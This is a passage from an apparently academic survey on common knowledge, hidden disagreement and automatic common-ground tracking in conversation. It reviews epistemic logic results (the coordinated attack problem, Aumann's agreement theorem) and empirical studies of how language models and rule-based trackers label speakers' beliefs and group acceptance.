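Halpern and Moses use the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced, to prove a general result about messages. Generals A and B are camped on separate hills and will win only if they attack together. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger on any trip.

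A sends B a plan to attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B does. B sends an acknowledgement, and that arrives too. A now knows that B knows, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement got through. Another acknowledgement from A would fix this and leave A with the same doubt. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, and common knowledge needs all of them:

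*K_B a*, then *K_A K_B a*, then *K_B K_A K_B a*, and so on

No number of messages is enough, as we can show by induction. If no messages are delivered, B never hears of the plan, so the generals can't coordinate. Suppose that *k* messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the last message is lost. So *k* messages are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

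More generally, Halpern and Moses show that when messages might not arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. Two people who can see the same clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but emailing each other can't give them common knowledge of a new date.

People do arrange things by email, and one explanation is that they rarely need certainty at every level. Halpern and Moses describe weaker states that real systems can reach, such as everyone coming to know something within a fixed time. They also discuss when people can safely act as if they had common knowledge, roughly when nothing those people will ever encounter would contradict it.

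Another reply is that people infer a few levels from a shared event rather than working them out one by one. Following the psychologist Herbert Clark, Ye and colleagues give three conditions for this. Everyone must have the information that the event happened, the event must indicate to everyone that everyone has this information, and it must indicate *p* to everyone. Priya reading the calendar aloud would meet these conditions if everyone were listening. "Learn Torch" would fail the last one, because it indicated different things to the lead and the engineer.

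### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people who start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before receiving any private information. Each then learns something and updates to a new probability, or posterior, for some event. Aumann proved that if these posteriors are common knowledge, they are equal.

Suppose two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimates to 1/2.

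To see why the theorem holds in general, let *P* be the set of worlds that chains of either person's arrows can reach from the actual one. If it is common knowledge that the first person's posterior for *A* is *q₁*, then it is *q₁* everywhere in *P*. The first person's information divides *P* into separate cells, *P₁*, *P₂* and so on, each containing worlds that this person can't tell apart. Within each cell the probability of *A* is *q₁*, so adding up the cells gives

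*Pr(A and P) = Σ Pr(A and Pⱼ) = q₁ × Σ Pr(Pⱼ) = q₁ × Pr(P)*

The probability of *A* given *P* is therefore *q₁*. The same argument with the second person's cells shows that it is *q₂*. The two people share a prior, so these are the same probability, and *q₁* = *q₂*.

Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely worlds, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The event happens in *a* and *d*, and the actual world is *a*. The first person can tell only whether the world is one of *a* and *b* or one of *c* and *d*, and so has a posterior of 1/2. The second can tell only whether the world is *d*, and so has a posterior of 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior. The two can still differ because the second person can't rule out *c*, and in *c* the first person couldn't rule out *d*, where the second would be certain of the event.

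Suppose they now say their numbers aloud. The second person's "1/3" deletes *d*. If the world were *c*, the first person would now know that the event had not happened, so this person deletes *c* by still saying "1/2". Only *a* and *b* are left, so the second person also moves to 1/2.

If two people's disagreement lasts, at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. They may have different priors, or their opinions may not be common knowledge. Aumann adds that people may respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic errors in updating. Hidden disagreements fail the common-knowledge condition by definition, so exchanging opinions may be enough to resolve them. If people still disagree after an honest exchange, further exchange is less likely to help. According to Aumann, the economist John Harsanyi thought there was no rational basis for different priors.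 Aumann notes that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree, but he does not consider the evidence conclusive.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that people have pooled what they know, either. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coins and want to know whether the coins match. Each puts the probability of a match at 50%, whatever they saw, and this is common knowledge. They agree but have learned nothing from each other, even though together they have enough information to answer the question, as in a hidden profile.

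### Evidence for and against the same proposition

People in a meeting often hear reasons on both sides. The models so far can represent whether Owen believes *h*, believes ¬*h* or has no view, but not his reasons. The logicians Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit developed models that also represent a person's evidence. *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (Khebour, Lai and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified version to track what recorded groups accept.

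A piece of evidence is the set of worlds it leaves open. A person has evidence for *p*, written [*E*]*p*, if *p* is true in every world of at least one of these sets. Suppose Owen finds a calendar that puts the 14th in the holidays, and a neighbour tells him that term starts on the 12th. The calendar's set contains only world 1 and the neighbour's contains only world 2, so Owen has both [*E*]*h* and [*E*]¬*h*. Belief, written [*B*]*p*, depends on combining compatible pieces of evidence. These two have no world in common, so Owen can't combine them, and having both doesn't make his beliefs contradictory.

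Khebour and colleagues use two rules for what happens when someone announces *p*:

*[!p][E]p*

*[E]p → [!p][B]p*

The first announcement of *p* creates evidence for *p*. If there is already evidence for *p*, announcing it again, for example by agreeing with it, turns it into a belief. This is closer to how meetings work than ordinary public announcement, because it separates what someone has said from what the group accepts. However, under the formal definition, an announcement still deletes the worlds where the statement is false, so a false statement would delete the actual world.

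### Limits of the logic

In the standard models, people know every logical consequence of what they know. Suppose Owen knows that the caterer needs three weeks' notice and that the 14th is two weeks away. If "the caterer can't do the 14th" follows from these facts, it is true in every world he considers possible, so the model represents him as knowing it. But Owen may never have put the two facts together. An observer who relied on the model would then miss the gap in his knowledge, which is the kind of problem the model was meant to find.

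One reply is to interpret *K* as implicit knowledge, which is everything that follows from what a person knows, whether or not they have noticed it. Awareness logic then defines explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge of something the person is also aware of. Hintikka later proposed adding "impossible" worlds, which contain contradictions that a person with limited time and ability might fail to spot. Either approach can represent Owen's oversight, but the observer still has to find out what Owen has noticed.

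Ordinary public announcement also assumes that what people say is true and that everyone understands it the same way. We can weaken the first assumption by treating "it's in the holidays" as an announcement that the speaker *believes* this, but this still assumes the speaker is sincere. The second assumption is harder to fix. When the lead said "learn Torch", he or she deleted the PyTorch worlds, while the engineer deleted the Lua worlds. A model that used one proposition for both readings would wrongly show common knowledge. Standard epistemic logic starts from a fixed list of propositions, so someone must think of both readings before the model can represent the misunderstanding.

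Models also grow quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no propositions give 1,024 combinations of facts, and twenty give more than a million. A model may also need several worlds with the same facts that differ only in what people believe. For instance, to represent Maya not realising that Priya has checked the calendar, we need two worlds where the 14th is in the holidays, one where Priya knows it and one where she doesn't. No fixed, finite number of worlds is enough for every possible belief about beliefs about beliefs, and so on. In practice, researchers can limit a model to the few propositions that matter for a task and to two or three levels of belief. That is enough for all the definitions of hidden disagreement in the table above, and for the kind of puzzles researchers now use to test language models.

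## Reading each speaker's beliefs from what is said

In a logical model we can stipulate that Priya doubts the date, but an observer of the meeting has to infer it, mostly from what she and the others say.

### Classifying turns as agreement or disagreement

The simplest version of the task is to decide whether a speaker is agreeing with someone, disagreeing, or doing neither. Galley, McKeown and colleagues (2004) tried this on recorded meetings in *Identifying Agreement and Disagreement in Conversational Speech*. Their program first matched each remark to the earlier one it responded to, using the words, the timing and the order of speakers. It then classified the response, considering who had agreed or disagreed earlier. It was right 86.9% of the time, 4.9 percentage points better than previous work.

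Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a classifier detects agreement and disagreement, because people spend most of a conversation doing neither. Wang, Yaman and colleagues (2011), in *Detection of Agreement and Disagreement in Broadcast Conversations*, labelled 27,071 utterances from talk shows, interviews and similar programmes, and only 2,589 were part of an agreement or disagreement. A classifier that always answered "neither" would be right 90% of the time but miss every agreement and disagreement.

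Wang and colleagues' classifier used word sequences, pauses, overlaps between speakers, speech rate, pitch and loudness. It also used neighbouring utterances, since "No, it isn't" is an agreement when it answers "This is not black and white, is it?" Because utterances that were neither agreements nor disagreements outnumbered the rest, the researchers split them into small groups, trained one model on each group together with all the agreements and disagreements, and averaged the models' predictions.

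| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, original data | 81.8% | 44.0% | 57.2% |
| Agreement, rebalanced data | 79.2% | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Disagreement, original data | 70.8% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Disagreement, rebalanced data | 69.2% | 46.9% | 55.9% |

Even the better version missed more than half of the disagreements, though people had voiced them on air. Prosodic features, which capture tone of voice, added only 1.5 points to F1 for disagreement and 0.7 for agreement before rebalancing.

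Other researchers looked for phrases that signal disagreement on any topic. According to *Topic Independent Identification of Agreement and Disagreement in Social Media Dialogue* (2017), strong cues in online debates include "I don't agree", "how can you" and "I do not understand". In a planning meeting, "I do not understand" may just be a request for help.

Language models can now do this kind of classification without special training. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) tested how well they judge whether participants in simulated decision conferences agree, and they outperformed some models trained specifically to detect people's stances. But the participants were also language models, and real colleagues may be less explicit.

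A label for a whole turn also leaves out what the person agreed to. When Owen said "yeah" to Maya's plan, he could have been agreeing to the date, the size, or both.

### From utterances to belief labels

In *Finding Common Ground* (not the paper on decision conferences), Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023) built what they believe is the first collection of conversations labelled for common ground. They used transcripts of phone calls between close friends or relatives.

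Annotators broke each utterance into propositions, replacing pronouns so that each proposition made sense by itself. Speaker A's "I thought I was going to get to see everybody" becomes three propositions: that A thought A was going to see everybody, that A was going to see everybody, and that A did see everybody. A presumably believes the first but not the last, so each proposition needs its own label.

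For each proposition, annotators then gave each speaker one of four labels. The examples here are for "the caterer is free on the 14th".

| Label | Abbreviation | What the speaker might say |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly true | CT+ | "The caterer's free that day" |
| Certainly false | CT− | "The caterer's booked that day" |
| Possibly true | PS | "The caterer might be free" |
| No belief expressed | NB | "I've never dealt with the caterer" |

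Finally, Markowska and colleagues recorded, separately from each speaker's point of view, whether the proposition was "just added" to the common ground, "already in" it or "rejected". They define common ground by what people believe, so their version is closer to common belief than to Stalnaker's version, which is based on acceptance.

They also wrote rules that let a program derive the common-ground label from the two belief labels:

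| The two speakers' belief labels | Common-ground label for both |
|---|---|
| Both certainly true | Just added, or already in |
| One certainly true, one possibly true | Just added as a possibility, or already in |
| Either one certainly false | Rejected |
| Either one no belief expressed | None |

The program chooses between "just added" and "already in" by searching the earlier conversation for a sufficiently similar proposition. The rules do not cover cases where two speakers both think something is possible.

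These rules make hidden disagreement harder to find in two ways. The label "rejected" covers both propositions that both speakers deny and propositions they disagree about, so an observer has to check the belief labels to tell which applies. The rules also always give both speakers the same common-ground label, so a program following them can't record, as a human annotator can, that Maya thinks the date is settled while Priya thinks it is still open.

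### How a later turn changes an earlier label

In one of the calls, speaker A asks whether B has been "leading the life of Reilly", which means living comfortably without much effort. B replies, "No. Not really." The annotators' labels change as follows:

| When | Proposition | A's belief | B's belief | Common ground, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the question | B has been leading the life of Reilly | Possibly true | Certainly false | Not yet decided |
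| After the answer | B has been leading the life of Reilly | Certainly false | Certainly false | Rejected |
| After the answer | B has *not* been leading the life of Reilly | Certainly true | Certainly true | Just added |

A's label changes because A has learned something. B knew the answer all along, so B's label stays the same, but the annotators could only fill it in after reading the reply. A program following the call live would have to leave B's belief blank, then go back and fill it in after the reply.

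For one turn, A and B have different beliefs and A doesn't know it. If B had laughed and changed the subject, the difference could have lasted for the rest of the call, and the annotators would have had no good reason to label B's belief "certainly false".

### What the annotators and models achieved

The collection contains four conversations, with 561 utterances and 1,295 propositions. Four annotators labelled beliefs and common ground for the same propositions. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.58 to 0.87, and a version of kappa for larger groups was 0.70. So people who read the same transcript mostly agree about what the speakers seem to believe. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, because nobody asked the callers what they believed.

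Markowska and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and FLAN-T5, on three of the conversations and tested them on the fourth. At best, the models gave the right belief label 82% of the time. But about 82% of the belief labels in the test conversation were "certainly true", so a program that always gave that label would have been about as accurate.

F1 for each label gives a better measure of the models' performance. The model with the best average scored 88% for "certainly true", 34% for "certainly false", 33% for "possibly true" and 19% for "no belief expressed". It was weakest on the labels that matter most for finding disagreement. The most common errors involved words such as "hope", "say" and "think". For example, a model treated something a speaker only hoped for as something both speakers were certain of.

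A model given the human annotators' belief labels spotted rejected propositions with an F1 of 99.5%. Without the labels, the best F1 was 27%. The main difficulty is therefore reading each person's beliefs rather than combining them. These tests also gave the models propositions that humans had extracted, whereas a complete system would have to extract its own. FLAN-T5's propositions scored 49 out of 100 for similarity to the human ones, compared with 56 to 84 between pairs of annotators.

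### Later attempts with larger models

These results come from small models trained on very little data. *Views Are My Own, But Also Yours* (2024) has since turned the conversations into a theory-of-mind benchmark. The closest later test of the labels uses FactBank, the news corpus from which Markowska and colleagues adapted them.

Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, asked language models to find each event in a sentence, identify whose belief about it the sentence reports, and label that belief. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the company presents the phase-out as true, while the writer only reports the company's claim. When a separate program found the events, the best F1 was 79% for the writer's own beliefs and 25% for beliefs the writer attributes to someone else.

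Murzaku and Rambow categorised 326 of the best model's errors on attributed beliefs: 150 were missed or spurious events, 123 had the wrong person or organisation as the believer, and only 53 had the wrong label. A meeting transcript that names each speaker makes the believer easier to identify, but not when one speaker reports another's belief, as when Owen says "Priya thinks the 14th is fine". The models are from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do considerably better.

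Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, dropped the fixed labels. They used recordings of pairs in which one person searched a building for boxes while the other, who had an incomplete map, gave directions over an audio link. After each of 1,142 utterances, a language model wrote down what each person believed, wanted and had committed to. Two human annotators did the same, also using video from the searcher's headcam, and a second language model compared the results.

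The comparison found over 1,200 discrepancies for OpenAI's o3-mini. About half were additions that the human record neither confirmed nor contradicted, such as a goal that nobody had expressed. Each utterance had several entries to compare, so one utterance could account for several discrepancies. Some discrepancies were unavoidable. If the searcher walks into another room without saying so, nobody could learn it from the transcript.

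Li, Gatt and Poesio instead record what the speaker and the listener each take an expression to refer to. With a language model's help, they labelled 13,000 expressions in conversations where the two participants have different information about a map. Full misunderstandings were rare once they treated different names for the same thing as equivalent. This approach could represent the Torch case correctly by recording the Lua version for the lead and PyTorch for the engineer. But the researchers could use the maps to work out what each expression might refer to, and an ordinary meeting has no similar reference.

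### Looking for friction

Another approach is to wait until a difference in beliefs disrupts the conversation. Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) studied such disruptions in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, using old chat logs where people asked for help with Ubuntu, a free operating system. In one log, a helper assumes that the other person knows how to use the "cd" command, and several messages later that person asks what to type.

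Three computer science students read 200 two-person conversations, containing 7,950 turns. (The paper also gives the total as 7,590, but its average of 39.75 turns per conversation makes 7,950.) They marked as friction each stretch where mistaken assumptions about the common ground disrupted the conversation, and explained why. They did not count ordinary requests for new information. They also rated how far each pair got with the problem.

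| Outcome | Conversations | Share with friction |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 59 | 64% |
| Some progress | 81 | 64% |
| Solved | 60 | 53% |

Sarkar and colleagues report a significant correlation between friction and success. The percentages in the table are weaker evidence, because a simple test comparing the solved conversations with all the others gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the gap could easily be chance. A hard problem could also cause both friction and failure. What happened after the friction may matter too. In a subset of 70 conversations, pairs that made no progress left 31% of explicit requests for repair unanswered (11 of 36), compared with 23% (17 of 75) for pairs that made some progress or succeeded, but these counts are small.

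Language models then searched for the same stretches. GPT-4o flagged 495, compared with the annotators' 266. When any overlap with a marked stretch counted as a match, its precision was 40%, recall 71% and F1 51%. When the boundaries also had to match, F1 fell to 22%.

When annotators were compared with each other on the same two measures, pairs scored between 44% and 66% on the first and between 14% and 26% on the second. GPT-4o's scores, though they look poor, were within both ranges. People do not agree well enough about where friction occurs for this test to show much more than that.

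GPT-4o missed more friction later in conversations, where understanding it depends on more of what came before. It did better when someone had explicitly asked for a repair. In one case it missed, nobody says they are confused. The helper suggests checking something with a program called nmap, and the other person asks "how about nmap?", meaning "how do I use it?" The helper takes this as a suggestion and replies, "yeah, i said nmap".

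Even when GPT-4o found the right part of the conversation, it sometimes got the cause wrong. In one case, a helper wrote "try" before a command, and the other person typed "try" as part of the command. GPT-4o flagged the problem but didn't identify the misreading. Two Linux experts compared 64 of its explanations with the annotators' and judged 58% equivalent, 34% somewhat similar and 8% different.

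Conversations can also fail without visible friction. The annotators marked no friction in 21 of the 59 conversations that made no progress. Perhaps nobody knew the answer, but a pair can also fail because of a misunderstanding that neither person notices.

### Predicting a degree of belief

Four labels can't easily represent someone who is fairly sure. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) asked language models to predict a probability instead. The conversations were negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers, and customers booking hotels and restaurants. For example, the models had to predict how certain one stranger was that they liked the other more than chance would suggest. Sicilia and Alikhani derived the true answers by converting ratings into probabilities, so these answers partly measure how strongly people felt as well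 as how sure they were.

The score is explained variance, which is about 0% for always predicting the average and 100% for perfect predictions. The models' raw answers scored far below zero. Sicilia and Alikhani rescaled each raw answer *P̂* to *αP̂ + β*, keeping the result between 0 and 1, and chose *α* and *β* using 100 examples. After rescaling, the models explained 1.5% of the variance on average and 7.5% at best.

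The models did best on the bookings, with an average of 4.2% after some further improvements, compared with 2.0% on the negotiations and 0.5% on the calls between strangers. This may be because negotiators have reasons to hide what they think and strangers have reasons to be polite. Another possible explanation is that the ratings for the bookings came from outsiders who judged how satisfied the customer seemed, so the models were predicting an impression of the conversation. In the other two sets, the participants rated their own feelings.

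People are not much better at this. After the same rescaling, human predictions explained 2.7% of the variance on the calls between strangers. If that is typical, much of what the strangers felt may not have been recoverable from the conversation.

Sicilia and Alikhani also define "false uncertainty" as *P − p*, where *P* is the probability a person gives to something and *p* is its actual probability. If Owen is 80% sure that Priya likes the plan, and the real chance is 50%, his false uncertainty is 30 percentage points. This comes close to measuring how wrong people are about each other, which an observer looking for hidden disagreement wants to know. No model that answered directly explained any of the variance in false uncertainty, even after rescaling, and the best specially trained method explained only 0.3% on average. One likely reason is that the method has to estimate both *P* and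 *p*, and the errors add up.

### Beliefs that leave no trace in the words

All of these methods need some trace of the belief in what people say or how they say it. If Priya says nothing about the 14th, the correct label is "no belief expressed", which doesn't help Maya. If she says "the 14th is fine" to avoid an argument, the correct label from the transcript is "certainly true", which isn't what she believes. Gestures and actions can supply some of the missing evidence, but she may be good at hiding her feelings.

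Searching for ambiguous words such as "Torch" would miss most of the hidden disagreements that Liu and colleagues studied. Disagreements about what a term means made up 24% of those in their artificial dialogues and 18% of 116 that participants in real meetings had confirmed. Most of the others were about such things as the criteria for a decision, its scope, or how to carry it out. For example, Maya and Owen could agree that volunteers will get a free lunch, and know what every word means, while only Owen is counting the people who help to set up the day before.

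## Keeping a running record of what the group accepts

To know what a group has accepted after half an hour of a meeting, an observer needs a record that carries over from one turn to the next, not just labels for single turns. The record has to change whenever somebody accepts, doubts or corrects something. Common ground tracking is the task of keeping this record automatically. A hotel-booking program keeps a similar record of the dates and room type a customer wants, but a common ground tracker has to record what several people have accepted between them.

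Khebour and colleagues built a tracker that applies the two rules for evidence and belief described earlier. Much of the later work starts from this tracker.

### The Weights Task and its three banks

The tracker follows groups of three people doing the Weights Task. Each group has a balance scale and five coloured blocks, and knows from the start that the red block weighs 10 grams. They must work out the other weights, which are 10 grams for blue, 20 for green, 30 for purple and 50 for yellow. They then look for the pattern, which is that each weight from green onwards is the sum of the two before it. All ten recorded groups found the right weights.

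This is about as easy as conversation gets for a tracker, because the participants have only a few things to disagree about and most of the evidence is on the table in view of a camera.

The tracker sorts propositions into three banks. The question bank holds what the group still has to settle. It starts with 25 yes-or-no questions, since each of the five blocks could weigh 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams. The evidence bank holds propositions that have some evidence behind them, and the fact bank holds those that all participants believe. Normally, a proposition moves from the question bank to the evidence bank when somebody states it, and from the evidence bank to the fact bank when somebody accepts it.

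### How an utterance changes the banks

A move classifier first labels an utterance as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt. It uses the words, the tone of voice, gestures, what people are doing with the blocks, and human labels for the kind of problem-solving going on. It also uses the three previous utterances.

A proposition extractor then works out what the person stated, accepted or doubted. Khebour and colleagues tried two versions. The first looks up the proposition that human annotators assigned to the utterance after watching the video. The second uses the text of the utterance, in which annotators have replaced words such as "they" with the names of the blocks. A language model encodes the utterance and the propositions as numbers, and the extractor picks the proposition whose encoding is most similar to the utterance's.

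Finally, a set of closure rules updates the banks. For each block, the program keeps a list of the weights that are still possible, along with the evidence for and against each. If someone states that the blue block weighs 10, the program adds evidence for that weight. If someone states that it is lighter than 30, the program adds evidence against 30, 40 and 50. An acceptance goes further and deletes every weight that conflicts with the accepted proposition. When only one weight is left for a block, the program puts it in the fact bank. Otherwise, weights with evidence for or against them go in the evidence bank, and the rest stay in the question bank.

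### The red and blue blocks

In one recording, Participant 3 puts the red and blue blocks on opposite sides of the scale and says they look "fairly equal". Participant 1 replies, "yeah, I suppose". Participant 3 then says "that's 20, these two are 10", meaning the red and blue blocks, and Participant 1 says "wait, let's see". In Khebour and colleagues' description, Participant 2 takes no part in the exchange.

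They say that red = blue is a fact because the group has accepted it. They class red = 10 and blue = 10 as only evidence, because nobody has accepted it yet. But applying their closure rules step by step gives a different result. The table shows only the entries about the weights of these two blocks.

| After this move | Questions | Evidence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | Is blue 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50? | None | red = 10 |
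| Participant 3 states that red = blue | Is blue 10? | blue ≠ 20, 30, 40, 50 | red = 10 |
| Participant 1 accepts that red = blue | None | None | red = 10, blue = 10 |
| Participant 3 states that red = 10 and blue = 10 | None | None | red = 10, blue = 10 |
| Participant 1 doubts that red = 10 and blue = 10 | None | None | red = 10, blue = 10 |

Since red weighs 10, accepting that red = blue makes blue = 10 a fact under these rules, even before anyone has said it. Participant 1's doubt doesn't change this, because the rules cover only statements and acceptances.

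This is the idealisation in epistemic logic that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Participant 1 may not have put the two facts together yet, may have thought "fairly equal" was too rough to count as equal, or may have doubted the "20". In any case, the fact bank shows the question as settled while Participant 1 is asking the others to wait.

Participant 2 poses another problem, because the fact bank is supposed to hold what *all* the participants believe, but only one of them has to accept something for it to be added.

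### How well the tracker did

Only 271 of the 1,822 utterances in the recordings had a label relevant to the common ground: 195 statements, 61 acceptances and 15 doubts. The classifier had only about a dozen examples of doubt to learn from, so Khebour and colleagues generated artificial examples of the rarer moves. Two annotators labelled the data independently, with a kappa of 0.50, and an expert settled their differences. This suggests that people often disagree about these labels even when they can watch the video.

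They trained the classifier ten times, leaving out a different group each time and testing on that group. Its weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label according to how common the label is, was 0.61. A program that called all 271 utterances statements would do almost as well, scoring about 0.60.

The classifier mostly erred by confusing statements with acceptances. In one group, it labeled "yeah they're together" an acceptance when the annotators had labeled it a statement, and it made the opposite mistake with "so okay". Mistaking a statement for an acceptance can cause one person's opinion to be recorded as something the whole group accepts.

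To score the complete tracker, Khebour and colleagues compared its banks with reference banks using the Dice coefficient. These are the averages over the ten groups, using the human-assigned propositions:

| Bank | All signals | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Evidence | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Facts | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Evidence and facts combined | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The combined score ignores which of the two banks a proposition is in. It is much higher than either separate score, so the tracker is far better at finding propositions than at putting them in the right bank. Gestures, actions and tone of voice raised the average score for facts, but they improved it in only five groups and lowered it in four.

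The test makes the tracker look better than it is. The extractor looked up the right answer for each utterance, so its success in finding the right propositions is weak evidence of its ability. When it worked from the text instead, it handled simple remarks but not ones about several blocks. From a remark that green was about twenty and that red and blue were "like ten and ten", it extracted red = 50, green = 20 and purple = 10, although the group had known the red block's weight from the beginning.

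The reference banks also come from running the same closure rules on the human labels. If the rules make blue = 10 a fact too early, the error can appear in both the reference banks and the banks being scored, so the score doesn't fall.

### Tracking a live conversation

In *TRACE*, VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) built a version that runs while people are talking. A depth camera films the group, and a speech recogniser transcribes what they say. Other modules locate the blocks and detect pointing, extending a cone from the finger to find which blocks fall inside it. If someone says "that's more than 20" while pointing at the purple block, the program replaces "that" with "purple block" before it classifies the move and extracts the proposition.

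TRACE also moves a proposition from facts back to evidence when someone doubts it. Participant 1's "wait, let's see" would reopen the question of the blue block. Taken literally, the rule would also demote red = 10, which the researchers had told the group. An acceptance makes a proposition a fact only if it is already in the evidence bank, which prevents some errors. In a demonstration video, someone says "okay, I guess this one's 10", and the classifier wrongly labels it an acceptance. Because nobody had yet stated that red = 10, the proposition stays out of the fact bank. If an utterance contains no proposition, as with a bare "yeah", TRACE treats it as referring to the last proposition anyone stated.

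On a gaming laptop, TRACE processed five to six frames per second during a session of about five minutes with three participants. VanderHoeven and colleagues consider this roughly the slowest acceptable speed for live tracking. The camera can follow about five people at most.

TRACE is much less accurate than the earlier tracker. VanderHoeven and colleagues tested it on four of the ten groups and compared it with the earlier tracker's words-only results. The averages are:

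| Bank | TRACE, live | Khebour and colleagues, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Evidence | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Facts | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Evidence and facts combined | 0.33 | 0.93 |

The earlier tracker's task was easier because it received only the utterances that annotators had marked as relevant, along with the human-assigned propositions. TRACE had to find the relevant utterances itself. Even so, its score for facts was zero in three of the four groups, so a facilitator in those sessions would have found essentially nothing correct in the fact bank. In two of those groups, TRACE had labelled too many utterances as statements and too few as acceptances, so correct propositions stayed in the evidence bank instead of moving to the fact bank.

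To find out where the errors came from, VanderHoeven and colleagues replaced one automatic input at a time with human annotation. The average combined score rose from 0.33 to 0.42 with a human transcript, to 0.43 with human labels for pointing, and to 0.35 with the correct block positions. No single replacement brought it close to 0.93. In one group the human transcript lowered the score, perhaps because the transcribers left out some overlapping speech that the recogniser picked up.

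Applying TRACE to an ordinary meeting would be harder than one might expect from these numbers. Its designers could list all 5,005 propositions that the task's format allows, and participants expressed 128 of them. To train the extractor, the designers had GPT-4 write ten example sentences for each of those 128. Nobody could list the possible propositions for a planning meeting in advance.

### When participants see different things

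In the Weights Task, everyone can see the same scale. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which no participant has all the information. Three directors each have a tablet showing one side of a Lego structure, but they aren't told which side it is. A fourth person, the builder, has no picture and is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The directors have to guide the builder to a structure that fits all three views, and the task ends when they agree that it does.

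Zhu and colleagues annotated the speech, gestures and actions of ten groups. Nine groups built the right structure, taking seven minutes on average. The other, Group 7, took 54 minutes and failed.

To calculate the common ground, they used three rules about evidence of belief. Seeing is believing, so people believe what they witness. Acting is believing, so the builder who puts a red block on a green one believes it is there. Saying is believing, so people believe what they assert. Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue*, write this last rule as

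*SAYₐφ → Bₐφ*

which means that if person *a* says *φ*, then *a* believes *φ*.

When at least two people accept a proposition, the program adds it to the common ground and records who accepted it. If one of them expresses doubt, the program removes that person from the list. If anyone denies the proposition, the program deletes the entry for everybody.

Zhu and colleagues compared how well these rules and three language models could determine what the structure looks like and what the group jointly believes. The first number in each pair is the average Dice score after each turn, and the second is the score at the end of the conversation.

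| What is predicted | Input | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen3 (4B) | GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Actions only | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.38 / 0.16 | not tested |
| Structure | Speech, gestures and actions | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.37 |
| Common ground according to the rules | Speech, gestures and actions | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.36 | used as reference |

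Adding speech and gestures made the models worse at following single turns but better at working out the final structure. The GPT models went from best to worst with this extra information. The rules scored higher than the GPT models on the structure, though not significantly, and lower than both small models at the end. Two of the models are very small and the others date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

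The models and the rules produced very different accounts of what the groups believed. This alone doesn't show which was wrong. But in Group 9, the easiest for most methods, Qwen and the rules both recovered about 90% of the final block structure, while their versions of the common ground overlapped by only 0.18. A good score on the structure is therefore poor evidence that a method has correctly inferred the group's beliefs.

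### The group that failed

For Group 7, Qwen and the GPT models matched the rules' version of the common ground perfectly, with Dice scores of 1.00 both turn by turn and at the end. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the participants being so confused that they had established almost nothing. The rules could extract very little common ground, and the models also returned small or empty sets.

A model can recognise when a group has little in common, and a facilitator might want that warning more than any other. But the score doesn't show that the models could tell *what* the participants disagreed about, and the same models did badly on groups that shared a good deal.

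Dice is also a poor measure for this case. When both sets are empty, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the researcher has to choose a value. VanderHoeven and colleagues count it as 0. The perfect scores for Group 7 suggest that Zhu and colleagues count it as 1, so a model that returned nothing in this case would score 0 in one study and 1 in the other. It is also puzzling that the rules' average score on the structure in Group 7 was 0.25, higher than in any of the successful groups, because this means the rules must have found something.

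### What the reference leaves out

Both tasks measure apparent acceptance, since no one asked the participants what they believed. The reference banks in the Weights Task come from labels for what people said and did. In the Lego task, Zhu and colleagues treat the structure on the table as an observable record of what the group has accepted.

Suppose Participant 2 suspects that the scale is broken but says "yeah" to a proposition to avoid holding everyone up. An annotator would label this an acceptance, and a tracker with a perfect score would record the proposition as a fact. An observer who noticed the doubt and left the proposition out would be more accurate but score lower. Because the labeling rule equates saying with believing, missing a hidden disagreement doesn't count as an error.

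The Lego structure has a similar weakness. The builder may place a block that satisfies two directors but contradicts the third one's picture. Until the third director notices and objects, the block counts as common ground.

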